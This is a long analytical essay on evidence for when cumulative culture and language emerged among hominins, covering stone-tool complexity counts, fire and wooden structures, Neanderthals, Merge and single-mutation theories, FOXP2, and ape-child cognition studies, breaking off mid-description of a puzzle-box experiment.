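Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the techniques used to make stone tools to estimate when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture. They studied 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. They reasoned that if a tool takes more techniques than one individual could plausibly discover, its maker must have learned from earlier generations. They used data from other primates and from experiments to estimate what one individual could discover.

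Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two units. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, fish for termites with brush-tipped sticks that they make themselves. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige's doctoral dissertation (2022), counts six units for these sticks: fraying the end, splitting the stick, separating the fibres, trimming it to length, stripping off leaves, and later restoring the brush. This count is generous because it pools the behaviour of several chimpanzees, and no single stick may have gone through all six.

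In one of the experiments, Mark Moore and Yinika Perston chose at random where to strike a core next, so they planned nothing beyond the next flake. This still produced rough handaxes, and the longest sequence took five units. In another, William Snyder, Jonathan Reeves and Claudio Tennie gave 28 people stones and a puzzle box that they could open only by cutting. The 25 who had no knowledge of early knapping techniques worked them out for themselves. Sequences by apes, beginners and random flaking ranged from one to six units, as ASU News reported in *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

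Until 1.8 million years ago, hominin toolmaking took two to four units. Over the next 1.2 million years the maximum reached seven, barely more than chimpanzees manage. After 600,000 years ago, toolmaking took five to 18 units. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, because only then did tool complexity rise quickly and significantly exceed the baselines. They also cite hearths, wooden structures and stone blades fixed to handles, which become easier to find in the Middle Pleistocene (about 774,000 to 129,000 years ago).

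### Was there a jump from seven to eighteen?

The range of five to 18 units covers all tools made since around 600,000 years ago, including those from the last few thousand years. It therefore doesn't by itself establish a leap at the start of that period, though the figures seem to suggest one. ScienceAlert describes such a leap, writing that toolmaking could require 18 units "by this point". Paige's dissertation analysed an earlier version of the data, with 56 sequences, and allows the period to be divided into shorter ones.

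| Period | Sequences | Fewest units | Median | Most units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to about 770,000 years ago | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 770,000 to 12,000 years ago | 28 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Last 12,000 years | 16 | 6 | 11.5 | 19 |

The maximum first rose after the long early period about 500,000 years ago at Boxgrove in England, where knappers used a sequence of nine units to make thin handaxes and resharpen them with a blow across the edge. Blades made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took the longest sequence, at 19 units. The published range stops at 18, although Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* also gives 19 for a Finnish blade. So the maximum rose by two units at first, then took nearly half a million years to rise by another ten.

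The maximum is a poor guide to a typical tool, and it tends to rise with sample size. There are 12 early sequences and 44 later ones, so some of the increase could come from the larger sample. The doubling of the median is harder to explain this way, because a larger sample doesn't push a median up. The median hardly changed in the last 12,000 years, although people took up farming and then industry in that time, so the number of techniques used to make a stone tool cannot be a good measure of human power.

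### How firm is the date?

Paige reached a different date in 2022. Knappers at Nyabusosi in Uganda used seven techniques about 1.8 million years ago, one more than the termite-fishing chimpanzees, and he concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. In 2024, he and Perreault asked when tools became *significantly* more complex than the baselines, and their answer was more than a million years more recent. The stricter test seems right, because a count of seven could easily be off by two or three in the model Paige used for recording errors, which he calls a kind of worst case.

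He also tried to date the change in pace directly. He divided the record into intervals of 100,000 years and counted how many units each interval added to the previous maximum. He then assumed that new units arrived at one average rate before some date and at another after it, and estimated both rates and the date. He estimated with 90 per cent probability that the date was between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he allowed for errors in dating and counting, the range stretched back to 2.71 million years ago. When he also removed most of the recent sequences, to correct for old sites being rarer, the range covered almost the whole record.

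That last correction left about three sequences from the past 770,000 years, too few to detect much. The best-supported dates still fell within the last million years, but the data are too sparse to rule out a much earlier change.

Other weaknesses come from the published reports. Archaeologists prefer to describe the impressive pieces at a site, so simple techniques get less attention than they should. Large collections are more likely to contain rare techniques, but the dataset does not record the size of each collection. It also leaves out Asia, South America and West Africa. Some sites mix the remains of many generations, so several simple toolmaking techniques could look like a single complicated one.

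A more basic doubt is whether complexity is a good measure of technological advance. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that evidence of inventions building on earlier ones is not evidence that technology grows more complex. People sometimes improve a technique by simplifying it, and Paige and Perreault's method would miss a tradition that improved this way.

### Could hominins have invented the earliest tools alone?

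The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, though that date is disputed. Their makers used a hammer and an anvil, as chimpanzees do to crack nuts. The Oldowan, in which toolmakers struck simple flakes from a core held in the hand, follows from about 2.9 million years ago. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) uses the spacing of the oldest finds to estimate that the Oldowan began earlier, 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago, and that stone flaking of any kind began about 3.9 million years ago. Key acknowledges that these figures look more precise than they are.

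Early tools don't necessarily mean that cumulative culture began early. Snyder and colleagues found that beginners can reinvent the basic techniques without a teacher. If *Australopithecus* could too, each generation might have started afresh. Some archaeologists see signs of copying instead. Dietrich Stout and colleagues argued in 2019 that local traditions best explain the differences between neighbouring collections of tools from Gona in Ethiopia, which are about 2.6 million years old.

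Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of African Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make the tools. This could mean that the tradition was unbroken, or that hominins constantly reinvented the technique, which they could have done quickly if the technique was easy.

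The experiments are limited because their subjects had modern brains and hands and had grown up with knives. Even the random flaking was done by someone skilled at striking a core. An *Australopithecus* might have needed help with things that a modern beginner can work out alone, in which case the baselines are too high and dependence on culture started earlier. This is why Paige and Perreault say that it goes back "at least" 600,000 years.

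### More than a million years of handaxes

By about 1.75 million years ago, hominins in East Africa were making handaxes, large tools flaked on both faces. This tradition, called the Acheulean, spread over much of Africa and Eurasia and lasted nearly 60,000 generations, until roughly 300,000 years ago. For at least a million years, no toolmaking sequence in Paige's data exceeds the seven units recorded at Nyabusosi.

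Such a long plateau is hard to reconcile with the view that culture must keep accelerating once it starts to accumulate. Raymond Corbey and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the form of handaxes might be partly genetic, more like a bird's song than a human tradition. Another possibility is that toolmaking had become as difficult as hominins could manage. Each added technique makes a sequence harder to learn and pass on, so further progress may have required longer childhoods, better teaching or better hands. Key notes that preparing the edge of a core before striking it, an innovation of about 500,000 years ago, takes more manual force than any earlier way of handling a core. The plateau also overlaps with the standstill in brain size that Gingerich found between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago.

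The Acheulean is known for changing little, but its name exaggerates how uniform it was. Paige points out that archaeologists have never defined such traditions by a consistent rule, and one label can cover a lot of variation. Hominins were already planning the removal of large flakes in South Africa about 900,000 years ago. Late in the Acheulean, people at Jaljulia in Israel struck planned flakes from finished handaxes. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* interprets this as one idea developing out of another, which looks like cumulative culture.

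One would expect a plateau followed by renewed progress whether hominins crossed a threshold around 600,000 years ago or gradually overcame some ordinary obstacle, such as weak hands or short childhoods, so stone tools alone can't separate these explanations.

### Fire, wood and handles

Wooden remains offer a check on when technology advanced. In 2023, Lawrence Barham and colleagues described two logs from Kalambo Falls in Zambia that hominins had joined crosswise by cutting a notch in the upper one. They estimated that the structure was about 476,000 years old, well before the earliest known *H. sapiens*. The builders must have shaped the parts with the finished structure in mind. The logs survived only because the ground was waterlogged, and archaeologists know of nothing similar for hundreds of thousands of years afterwards. It seems much more likely that nearly everything hominins built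 in wood has rotted than that very few of them built in wood.

Hominins could keep a natural fire going long before they could light one. Key regards the use of fire as certain by 780,000 years ago and possible by 1.5 to 1.0 million years ago. In *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022) detected burning at an Israeli site where nothing was visibly burnt, which suggests that excavators have overlooked other cases. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence from South Africa for fire use in the Early Pleistocene, which ended about 774,000 years ago.

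Making fire is harder to detect. At Barnham in Suffolk, excavators found traces of repeated burning about 400,000 years old, along with two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. Rob Davis and colleagues published the find in *Nature* in December 2025. Until then, the oldest known case of striking sparks from pyrite was about 50,000 years old, according to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, so this one site pushed the date back by some 350,000 years. Pyrite disintegrates in damp air, according to *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, so most of the evidence has probably vanished, and there may be older cases.

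Hafting, the fixing of a stone blade to a handle, may be the best sign of accumulated knowledge, because it combines the separate skills of preparing a blade, a shaft and something to bind them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that learning to make such tools by watching alone is extremely difficult, especially when they need glue. Simple hafting goes back about 500,000 years, although some archaeologists dispute the oldest examples.

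The finds at Kalambo Falls and Barnham and the first hafted tools are all less than 600,000 years old, so they are compatible with Paige and Perreault's date but can't confirm it, because they don't show what came before. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might have appeared earlier and left no trace. Paige and Perreault have good evidence that cumulative culture existed by the Middle Pleistocene, but much weaker evidence that it started then.

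### Neanderthals had it too

Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* may have split at about the time Paige and Perreault give for the start of cumulative culture, or somewhat later. If the ability came before the split, both should have had it, and their tools suggest that they did. In Paige's dissertation, the toolmaking sequences of Neanderthals and their close relatives use nine to 13 units, with a median of 10.5. Those of *H. sapiens* before 12,000 years ago use seven to 15, with a median of 10.

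Much of the Neanderthals' skill went into the Levallois method, in which a toolmaker shapes a stone core so that a single blow detaches a flake of the intended form. Neanderthals also attached handles to tools, and Science News attributes the Barnham fires to them.

The comparison rests on six sequences for Neanderthals and their relatives and 11 for *H. sapiens*, so it would detect only a large difference. Paige also counted the types of tool and core at 122 sites. The median was eight types for *H. sapiens* and 6.5 for Neanderthals and their relatives. He describes this difference as not significant but reports a p-value of 0.02, which most researchers would call significant. *H. sapiens* may therefore have had a somewhat wider range of tools, though the comparison includes nearly six times as many *H. sapiens* sites, and they cover a larger area.

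The Neanderthals are a problem for the threshold argument. They had large brains, learned complicated techniques from one another and made fire. If cumulative culture was the threshold, they crossed it, but they never became numerous or powerful.

### The "human revolution"

One response is to look for a later threshold that only *H. sapiens* crossed. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, argued that people in Africa looked modern long before they behaved in modern ways. In his account, art, ornaments, shaped bone tools and better hunting and fishing appeared together about 50,000 years ago, and people then spread from Africa and replaced the Neanderthals. He suspected that a genetic mutation had reorganised the brain. His theory is a very pure version of the missing-ingredient account, because one small biological change soon leads to enormous results.

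Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that there seemed to be a revolution because researchers had concentrated on Europe. *H. sapiens* settled there late and brought skills that were already old. In Africa, the same skills had appeared one at a time, in different places, over about 200,000 years.

Later discoveries have mostly supported them. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) lists the age at which each of 103 innovations became established. Ornaments made from natural objects date to 140,000 years ago, formal burial to 120,000, abstract engraving to 110,000 and bone spear points to 75,000. These parts of Klein's package became established at different times, well before 50,000 years ago.

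Some evidence still supports Klein's view. Every kind of picture of a recognisable thing on that list is 45,000 years old or younger. (In 2024, Adhi Agus Oktaviana and colleagues dated a painted scene with a pig in Sulawesi, Indonesia, to at least 51,200 years ago, but this barely affects the argument.) Robert Kelly and colleagues also tested whether the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago merely reflects better preservation, and concluded that it does not. So people probably started producing much more art and ornament at about the time Klein said.

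This is hard to attribute to a change in the brain. Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will, in *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), describe complex behaviour in Africa as a patchwork that depended on local populations and environments, with advances that often faded away. For example, people in southern Africa made finely worked spear tips, known as Still Bay points, from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago, or for about 280 generations, and then stopped. A useful mutation would not disappear and return in this way once it had spread through a population, but a skill can vanish when too few people practise it.

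The absence of art is also poor evidence that people lacked the ability to make it. Colagè and d'Errico point out that some African foragers today leave hardly any lasting trace of symbolic behaviour because they move often and use materials that decay.

### Stepwise change over 3.3 million years

Colagè and d'Errico assembled their list to find out how hominins passed on what they knew. For each innovation, they chose the simplest kind of learning that would have been enough to pass it on, such as watching from nearby, watching an expert who deliberately slows down, or hearing an explanation during a demonstration. They based these scores on experiments, studies of traditional societies and observations of other primates, then consulted specialists and changed about 12 per cent of the scores in response.

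They found no abrupt change. Deliberate demonstration dominated from about 2 million to 400,000 years ago, and explanation gradually took over between about 400,000 and 200,000 years ago. They argue that this rules out a single biological change as the source of modern human thinking, though they report faster change around 300,000 to 200,000 and 100,000 to 50,000 years ago.

The scores are judgements by people who presumably knew roughly how old each innovation was, and who may have scored older skills as simpler because they expected them to be. The paper also tests its dates by randomly shifting a third of them by up to 10 per cent and another third by up to 20 per cent, and the order barely changes. This gives the order some support, although shifts of this size can hardly rearrange a list that runs from 3.3 million to 6,000 years ago. The test doesn't measure pace, because the order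 would be the same whether the changes came in bursts or at a steady rate.

Their finding is about how people learned. The number of new things to learn did not grow at all steadily, as a count of the innovations on their list makes clear:

| Period | New innovations | Per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago | 18 | 0.7 |
| 600,000 to 100,000 years ago | 33 | 6.6 |
| Last 100,000 years | 52 | 52 |

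The rate of innovation rises about tenfold and then about eightfold. Part of this rise comes from how innovations are categorized, since pictures and engravings alone supply 11 innovations, ten of them from the last 100,000 years. Recent things also survive better. The study found no link between an innovation's age and how well it preserves, but it could only check innovations that had left some trace. Even so, a great many older inventions would have to be missing from the record for the rate to have been constant.

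Unlike a jump, an accelerating curve has no single date of sudden change, and its most recent part always looks the most dramatic. This may be why archaeologists who study different periods have each found a revolution in their own period.

### How sudden is a step of 100,000 years?

Paige's estimates, which allow for errors in dating and counting, range from 0.4 to 7.7 new units per 100,000 years after the pace picked up. Assuming 25 years to a generation, the most complex toolmaking gained one technique about every 500 generations at the fastest rate and one every 10,000 at the slowest. Even in this faster period, a knapper would have made tools in much the same way as distant ancestors had.

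Yudkowsky's fission example shows how a threshold could fit such slow change. At *k* = 1.0006, a reaction grows only elevenfold in 4,000 generations. If each generation of hominins had added 0.06 per cent to what it inherited, nobody would have noticed the change, but their descendants 100,000 years later would have known eleven times as much. Hominins could therefore have crossed a real threshold when they began to learn slightly more than they forgot, without any apparent leap at the time.

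Dating error can also make gradual and sudden changes look alike. Barham and colleagues' date for the Kalambo Falls structure has a margin of 23,000 years either way. The resulting 46,000-year window is about four times as long as the period from the first farms to the present. If a new technique had swept across a continent in 1,000 years, errors of this size would spread the dates of its first appearances over tens of thousands of years, making its adoption look slow. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a long series of small improvements will look like one big step if no site survives from a stretch of 200,000 years.

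Disagreement about what counts as a first appearance causes even larger differences. Key dates barbed bone points to 800,000 years ago, and Colagè and d'Errico date them to 95,000 years ago, a gap of about 28,000 generations. Key accepts the earliest example, whereas Colagè and d'Errico date an innovation from when it turns up consistently, and neither rule is wrong.

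## Did language appear suddenly?

Language is the most popular candidate for a single missing ingredient that human ancestors might have acquired. Every human population has it and no other species does. It could also account for much else that sets humans apart, since people who can talk can explain a technique or plan a hunt. Some linguists think the core of language is simple enough that a small change in the brain might have produced it.

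The origin of language is hard to date because speech leaves no fossils and the oldest writing is only about 5,000 years old. Researchers rely on indirect evidence from tools, ornaments, skulls and genes. *The mystery of language evolution* argues that even complex stone tools, controlled fire and simple burials provide no evidence about grammar, because hominins could have managed all of these without modern minds. Proposed dates range from about 80,000 to well over a million years ago.

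### One operation in one step

The best-known theory of a sudden origin comes from the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky. In their book *Why Only Us* (2016), they reduce the core of grammar to one operation, Merge, which joins two units into a new unit. Merge can then use the new unit as an ingredient. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, give the example of joining "the" and "book" to make {the, book}, and then joining that to "bought" to make {bought, {the, book}}. A speaker can keep going:

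- Ann bought the book.
- Bob thinks Ann bought the book.
- Carol knows Bob thinks Ann bought the book.

There is no longest sentence, because anyone can make a sentence longer by adding that someone knows or thinks it. Merge can also reuse part of a unit it has already built. For example, joining "what" to {bought, {what}} gives {what, {bought, {what}}}. This is the theory's explanation for why "what" comes first in a question but still means the thing somebody bought.

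Berwick and Chomsky argue that such an operation must have arisen all at once, since "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". They also argue that there was too little time for several mutations. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, supporters of Merge date it to between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely around 80,000. The first person with Merge would have had nobody to talk to, but Berwick and Chomsky don't see this as a problem because they think Merge originally benefited private thought.

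In *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, Martins and Boeckx (2019) reply that an operation can be simple to describe and still need complicated biology. Half-counting and half-bipedalism are as hard to imagine as half of Merge, yet nobody concludes that one mutation made our ancestors walk upright. They add that the kind of Merge that joins separate units could have evolved before the kind that reuses parts.

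Berwick and Chomsky have a good answer to that last suggestion. They argue that each kind is Merge with an extra restriction, and therefore more complicated than Merge itself. But they accept that formal simplicity doesn't, in general, settle how many steps evolution took, and that many steps towards language came before Merge. That makes their theory a claim about the last part of a system that took a long time to evolve.

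The appeal to infinity is also probably weaker than it looks. Every sentence people say is finite, and a brain that could nest phrases three or four deep would handle nearly all of them. Even if such limits come from memory rather than grammar, as Berwick and Chomsky could reply, natural selection can only favour what individuals manage to do, and managing three levels instead of two would be a small and useful improvement.

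### How likely is one big mutation?

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument about time. (Boeckx was an author of this paper too.) They granted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and split the problem in two: how likely a mutation of a given size is to arise, and how likely it is to spread to everyone once it has.

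They measure a mutation's size by its selection coefficient, *s*. If people without the mutation have an average of one surviving child each, people with it have an average of 1 + *s*. Even a useful mutation usually disappears, because its first carrier may die young or happen not to pass it on. In a reasonably large population, the chance that it eventually spreads to everyone is about 1 − *e*^(−2*s*/(2+*s*)). Bigger mutations are much more likely to spread, which is the strong point of the single-mutation theory.

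For the chance of a mutation arising, de Boer and colleagues use a result from the geneticist H. Allen Orr. In a species that is already well adapted, few mutations help at all, and those that do follow an exponential distribution, in which large effects are extremely rare. The researchers set the average effect at 1/30, so the share of helpful mutations with an effect of at least *s* is *e*^(−30*s*). Putting numbers into the two formulas gives:

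| Selection coefficient | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance that one of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 0.1 | 5 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 49 per cent |

A mutation that doubles the number of surviving children is about five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10 per cent, but is roughly 500 billion times rarer. De Boer and colleagues then simulated a population of 1,500, adding up random successful mutations until their total advantage reached 1. This took about 16 mutations on average with their formula, and almost every run included at least one with an effect between 0.1 and 0.4. The number of mutations isn't a problem for the timetable, because several can spread at once, and if one dies out, a similar one is likely to arise later.

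The exact odds are not very reliable. The average effect comes from experiments on viruses, which gave values between 1/53 and 1/37, and de Boer and colleagues rounded up to avoid a bias against large mutations. Nobody has comparable data for humans. The assumption that Merge doubled the number of surviving children matters even more. If Merge added only 20 per cent, a single mutation would be quite believable, because about one helpful mutation in 400 would be large enough, and one of that size would have a one-in-six chance of spreading.

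The model also assumes that each small mutation is useful by itself, which is false if half of Merge is worthless. So the model gives de Boer and colleagues a convincing reply to the claim that there was no time for many mutations, but not to the claim that Merge is all or nothing. They also found that a mutation is much less likely to spread if it helps only when other people have it too, which is a problem for gradual theories in which language was for communication from the start.

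### The gene that seemed to fit

For a few years, a gene called FOXP2 looked like good evidence that language had a recent origin. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, recounts how researchers studied a family in which fifteen people over three generations had trouble with the rapid mouth movements of speech, and with producing and understanding language. In 2001 they traced the disorder to a fault in one copy of FOXP2. The next year, geneticists reported that the human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee's in two places, and that the surrounding DNA showed signs of a selective sweep within the last 200,000 years. In a sweep, a useful mutation spreads so fast that it carries neighbouring DNA along with it, leaving people unusually similar in that part of the genome.

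In 2007 another team found both changes in Neanderthal DNA, so they probably arose before the two lineages split. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues then re-examined the supposed sweep, which had been inferred from the DNA of only 20 people, in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018). They repeated the test on 53 genomes from around the world. It gives a strongly negative score where a sweep may have happened. When they pooled everyone, FOXP2 scored −1.305, among the lowest 5 per cent of the genome, but when they tested Africans and non-Africans separately, it scored an unremarkable −0.57 and −0.66. Mixing populations with different histories had produced the signal, and they found the same thing in a second, larger set of genomes.

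This removes the evidence for a recent sweep, but an older one remains possible because a separate test for ancient selection was inconclusive. FOXP2 still matters for speech, but Fisher calls it "one piece of an extremely elaborate puzzle". Its two famous amino acid changes may not both matter. *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions* reports that only one of them alters how connections between neurons change in mice, and that the other also occurs in carnivores and birds.

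Geneticists now mostly look for many small influences on language. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) examined stretches of DNA that changed quickly after our split from chimpanzees but before our split from Neanderthals. These stretches make up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome. In 350 American children, variants in them accounted for 4 per cent of the differences in how well the children repeated sentences, slightly more than the 3.7 per cent the researchers could attribute to variants elsewhere. The researchers found no link between these stretches and non-verbal intelligence, and much larger samples supported the link with language.

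This fits an early, gradual origin, but only indirectly. All living populations have language, and a mutation that everyone shares can't be the reason one child repeats sentences better than another. If a single mutation did produce Merge, this method would not detect it.

### Throats and ears

The shape of the throat affects which sounds a speaker can make. In adult humans, the horizontal part of the vocal tract, through the mouth, is about as long as the vertical part, down the throat. This helps us produce clearly different vowels, such as those in "see" and "ma". *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (Ekström, Gärdenfors and colleagues, 2025) reviews reconstructions that give Neanderthals a horizontal-to-vertical ratio of about 1.3 to 1, because they had long faces and short necks. Among 55 living adults, the most extreme ratio was 1.24 to 1.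 Neanderthals may therefore have had a smaller range of sounds, but Ekström and colleagues say that most researchers have long thought Neanderthals had some form of language.

Soft tissue rots, so all of these reconstructions are partly guesswork. Older ones relied on the angle of the base of the skull, which turned out to be a poor guide. Anatomy also can't be the main reason apes don't talk, since captive chimpanzees have learned to say "mama". Our low larynx makes choking more likely. *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* argues that selection would not have kept it low unless hominins already had brains that could control speech.

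Hearing seems at first to be better evidence, because ear bones fossilise. In *Neanderthals and Homo sapiens had similar auditory and speech capacities* (2021), Conde-Valverde, Martínez and colleagues used scans of Neanderthal skulls to model which frequencies their ears transmitted well. The range was about as wide as ours, so the researchers inferred that Neanderthal vocal communication was as efficient as modern speech.

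However, Stoessel, David and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory thresholds compatible with optimal speech reception*, measured how well sound passes through the ears of four chimpanzees, three bonobos and 11 humans, and found that it passes through the apes' ears better than ours at most of the frequencies used in speech. The two studies measured different things, so the Neanderthal result may well be correct. But if chimpanzees have ears that suit speech and don't talk, such ears are weak evidence that Neanderthals talked.

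*On the antiquity of language* (Dediu and Levinson, 2013) combines anatomical, genetic and archaeological evidence to argue that something like modern language is at least half a million years old. That seems more likely than not for speech. The evidence doesn't establish the same for grammar, because a Neanderthal could have had our version of FOXP2, good hearing and a large vocabulary and still have lacked Merge.

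### Toolmaking as a kind of grammar

Toolmaking may be closer evidence of grammar than the anatomy of ears or throats. A knapper prepares an edge in order to strike off a flake, and strikes off the flake to thin a handaxe, so the actions nest inside one another much as phrases do. Key reviews work by Dietrich Stout and colleagues, who found that making later Acheulean handaxes takes more complex sequences than striking Oldowan flakes. In brain scans, making handaxes activates regions that people also use for language. In a teaching experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues, people passed on knapping skills better when they could teach, and especially when they could talk.

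*Human language evolution*, which builds on Chomsky's own approach to grammar, proposes that Merge developed gradually from the planning of physical actions. If so, something like half of Merge did exist, and it served a different purpose.

The experiments can't show which came first, since everyone who took part already had language. Their brains might use the same regions for both tasks because both involve long sequences. The link also doesn't clearly date the origin of language. Key suggests that hominins may have needed language to make Acheulean tools, which would date language to around 1.8 million years ago, but he also notes that the evidence for reliance on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago points to a later origin for complex language.

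### Language by 135,000 years ago?

In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) use genetic evidence rather than tools or bones. They reason that the capacity for language must have existed before the first living populations separated, because all of them have full language. Otherwise, some people today would have no language or a fundamentally different kind. Genetic studies broadly agree that the earliest split was between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else.

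To date the capacity for language, Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023. The studies' ranges are wide, with one including dates as recent as 53,000 years ago and another as early as 210,000, but the median for whole genomes is about 135,000. This date only limits how late the capacity could have arisen. It is consistent with an origin 140,000 or a million years ago, and it can't show whether the capacity arose in one step. But it conflicts with the idea that Merge first appeared around 80,000 years ago.

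The conflict would disappear if the populations kept interbreeding after they began to separate. A mutation that arose in one could then have crossed into the other, and a very useful mutation would have spread easily from just a few mixed families. The inference is therefore weakest for the kind of mutation that Berwick and Chomsky propose.

The same reasoning gives the same date for any ability that all humans share. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* applies it to music. The method dates only the split between populations, and each ability could be much older.

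### Sudden origins and sudden effects

Miyagawa and colleagues suggest that language triggered the wider use of pigments, ornaments and engravings from about 100,000 years ago. On this view, people were capable of language before they used it in ways that changed their lives. The linguist Riny Huybregts has proposed that people at first used this capacity only for thought and began to speak later.

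A capacity can go unused for a long time. People 100,000 years ago presumably had brains that could have learned to read, but nobody invented writing for another 95,000 years. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no common sign language until new schools brought them together in the late 1970s, and they then created one within a generation, though their brains had not changed. Similarly, a burst of ornaments or engravings might reflect a new custom or more contact between groups rather than a mutation.

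Even if language arose suddenly, its effects could easily have been slow. Suppose Berwick and Chomsky are right that one person was born with Merge 80,000 years ago. That person would have thought better but had no one to share those thoughts with, and farming would still have been 70,000 years away.

A series of mutations could also have had an abrupt effect. If language took 16 mutations, the first 15 might have made little visible difference, and the 16th might have let children reliably learn everything their parents had to say, so that each generation could add to it. The threshold argument requires an abrupt effect of this kind but not a single mutation, so de Boer and colleagues' result doesn't refute it. But an abrupt effect should have produced a lasting change in what people made, and in Africa many of the new skills appeared in one region and then faded away.

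## Does the human advantage lie in individual minds or in shared knowledge?

Skills that appear in one region and then vanish seem to depend more on groups of people than on individual brains. That complicates any lesson for AI. If each person is far cleverer than an ape, human evolution shows how much a somewhat better mind can achieve. But if people are powerful mainly because they draw on what millions of others have worked out, human evolution is much weaker evidence about what one better mind could do alone.

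### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to develop their other cognitive abilities. The rival view is that a bigger brain makes people better at thinking in general. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia on the same 16 tasks. The children could talk but were years away from school. If humans have more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on every kind of task.

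In the physical tasks, for example, participants had to track a reward as it changed places or choose the larger of two amounts. In the social tasks, they had to follow someone's gaze, work out what a person was trying and failing to do, or copy a demonstrated solution. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
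| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. At two and a half, a human brain is roughly four-fifths of its adult size and already more than twice as big as an adult chimpanzee's. The tie on physical tasks is therefore hard to explain if brain size alone accounts for the human advantage.

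However, the tie depends heavily on one trial. The children clearly beat the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. The chimpanzees matched them overall because 74 per cent of the chimpanzees used a stick to pull in a reward, compared with only 23 per cent of the children. Without that task, the causality scores would be 80 per cent for children and 63 per cent for chimpanzees. Guessing also hides differences, because participants could succeed by luck on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones.

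The social gap between children and chimpanzees also comes mostly from one task. Copying a demonstrated solution accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, although it took only three trials and makes up a third of the social score. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes, such as other people's thoughts, which would be a more general kind of intelligence than their hypothesis proposes.

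The most common objection is that the children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and some were 21. Herrmann and colleagues chose young children because they expected adults, after years of absorbing their culture, to be far ahead on physical tasks as well. But adults would also be far ahead if human brains took longer to mature. Testing children at one age can't separate these explanations, and nobody can raise a child without culture to find out.

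Another objection is that humans ran the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage on tasks that involved reading or copying the experimenter. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that apes do better with partners of their own species, and that bolder apes did no better on the social tasks. They add that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. This somewhat supports the objection. People have bred dogs to live with them, so the social tasks may partly measure skill at dealing with humans.

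Recent work makes apes look more capable on both kinds of task. Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported in 2025 that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. Later that year, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues found that chimpanzees changed their minds about where food was when they got stronger evidence. Neither result removes the large gap between apes and humans in copying.

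### The puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), tested whether groups could build on one another's discoveries. Their puzzle box had three stages that had to be completed in order. Sliding a door released a piece of carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further to release apple, and turning a dial released grapes. Children aged three and four got stickers instead, with the best ones last.

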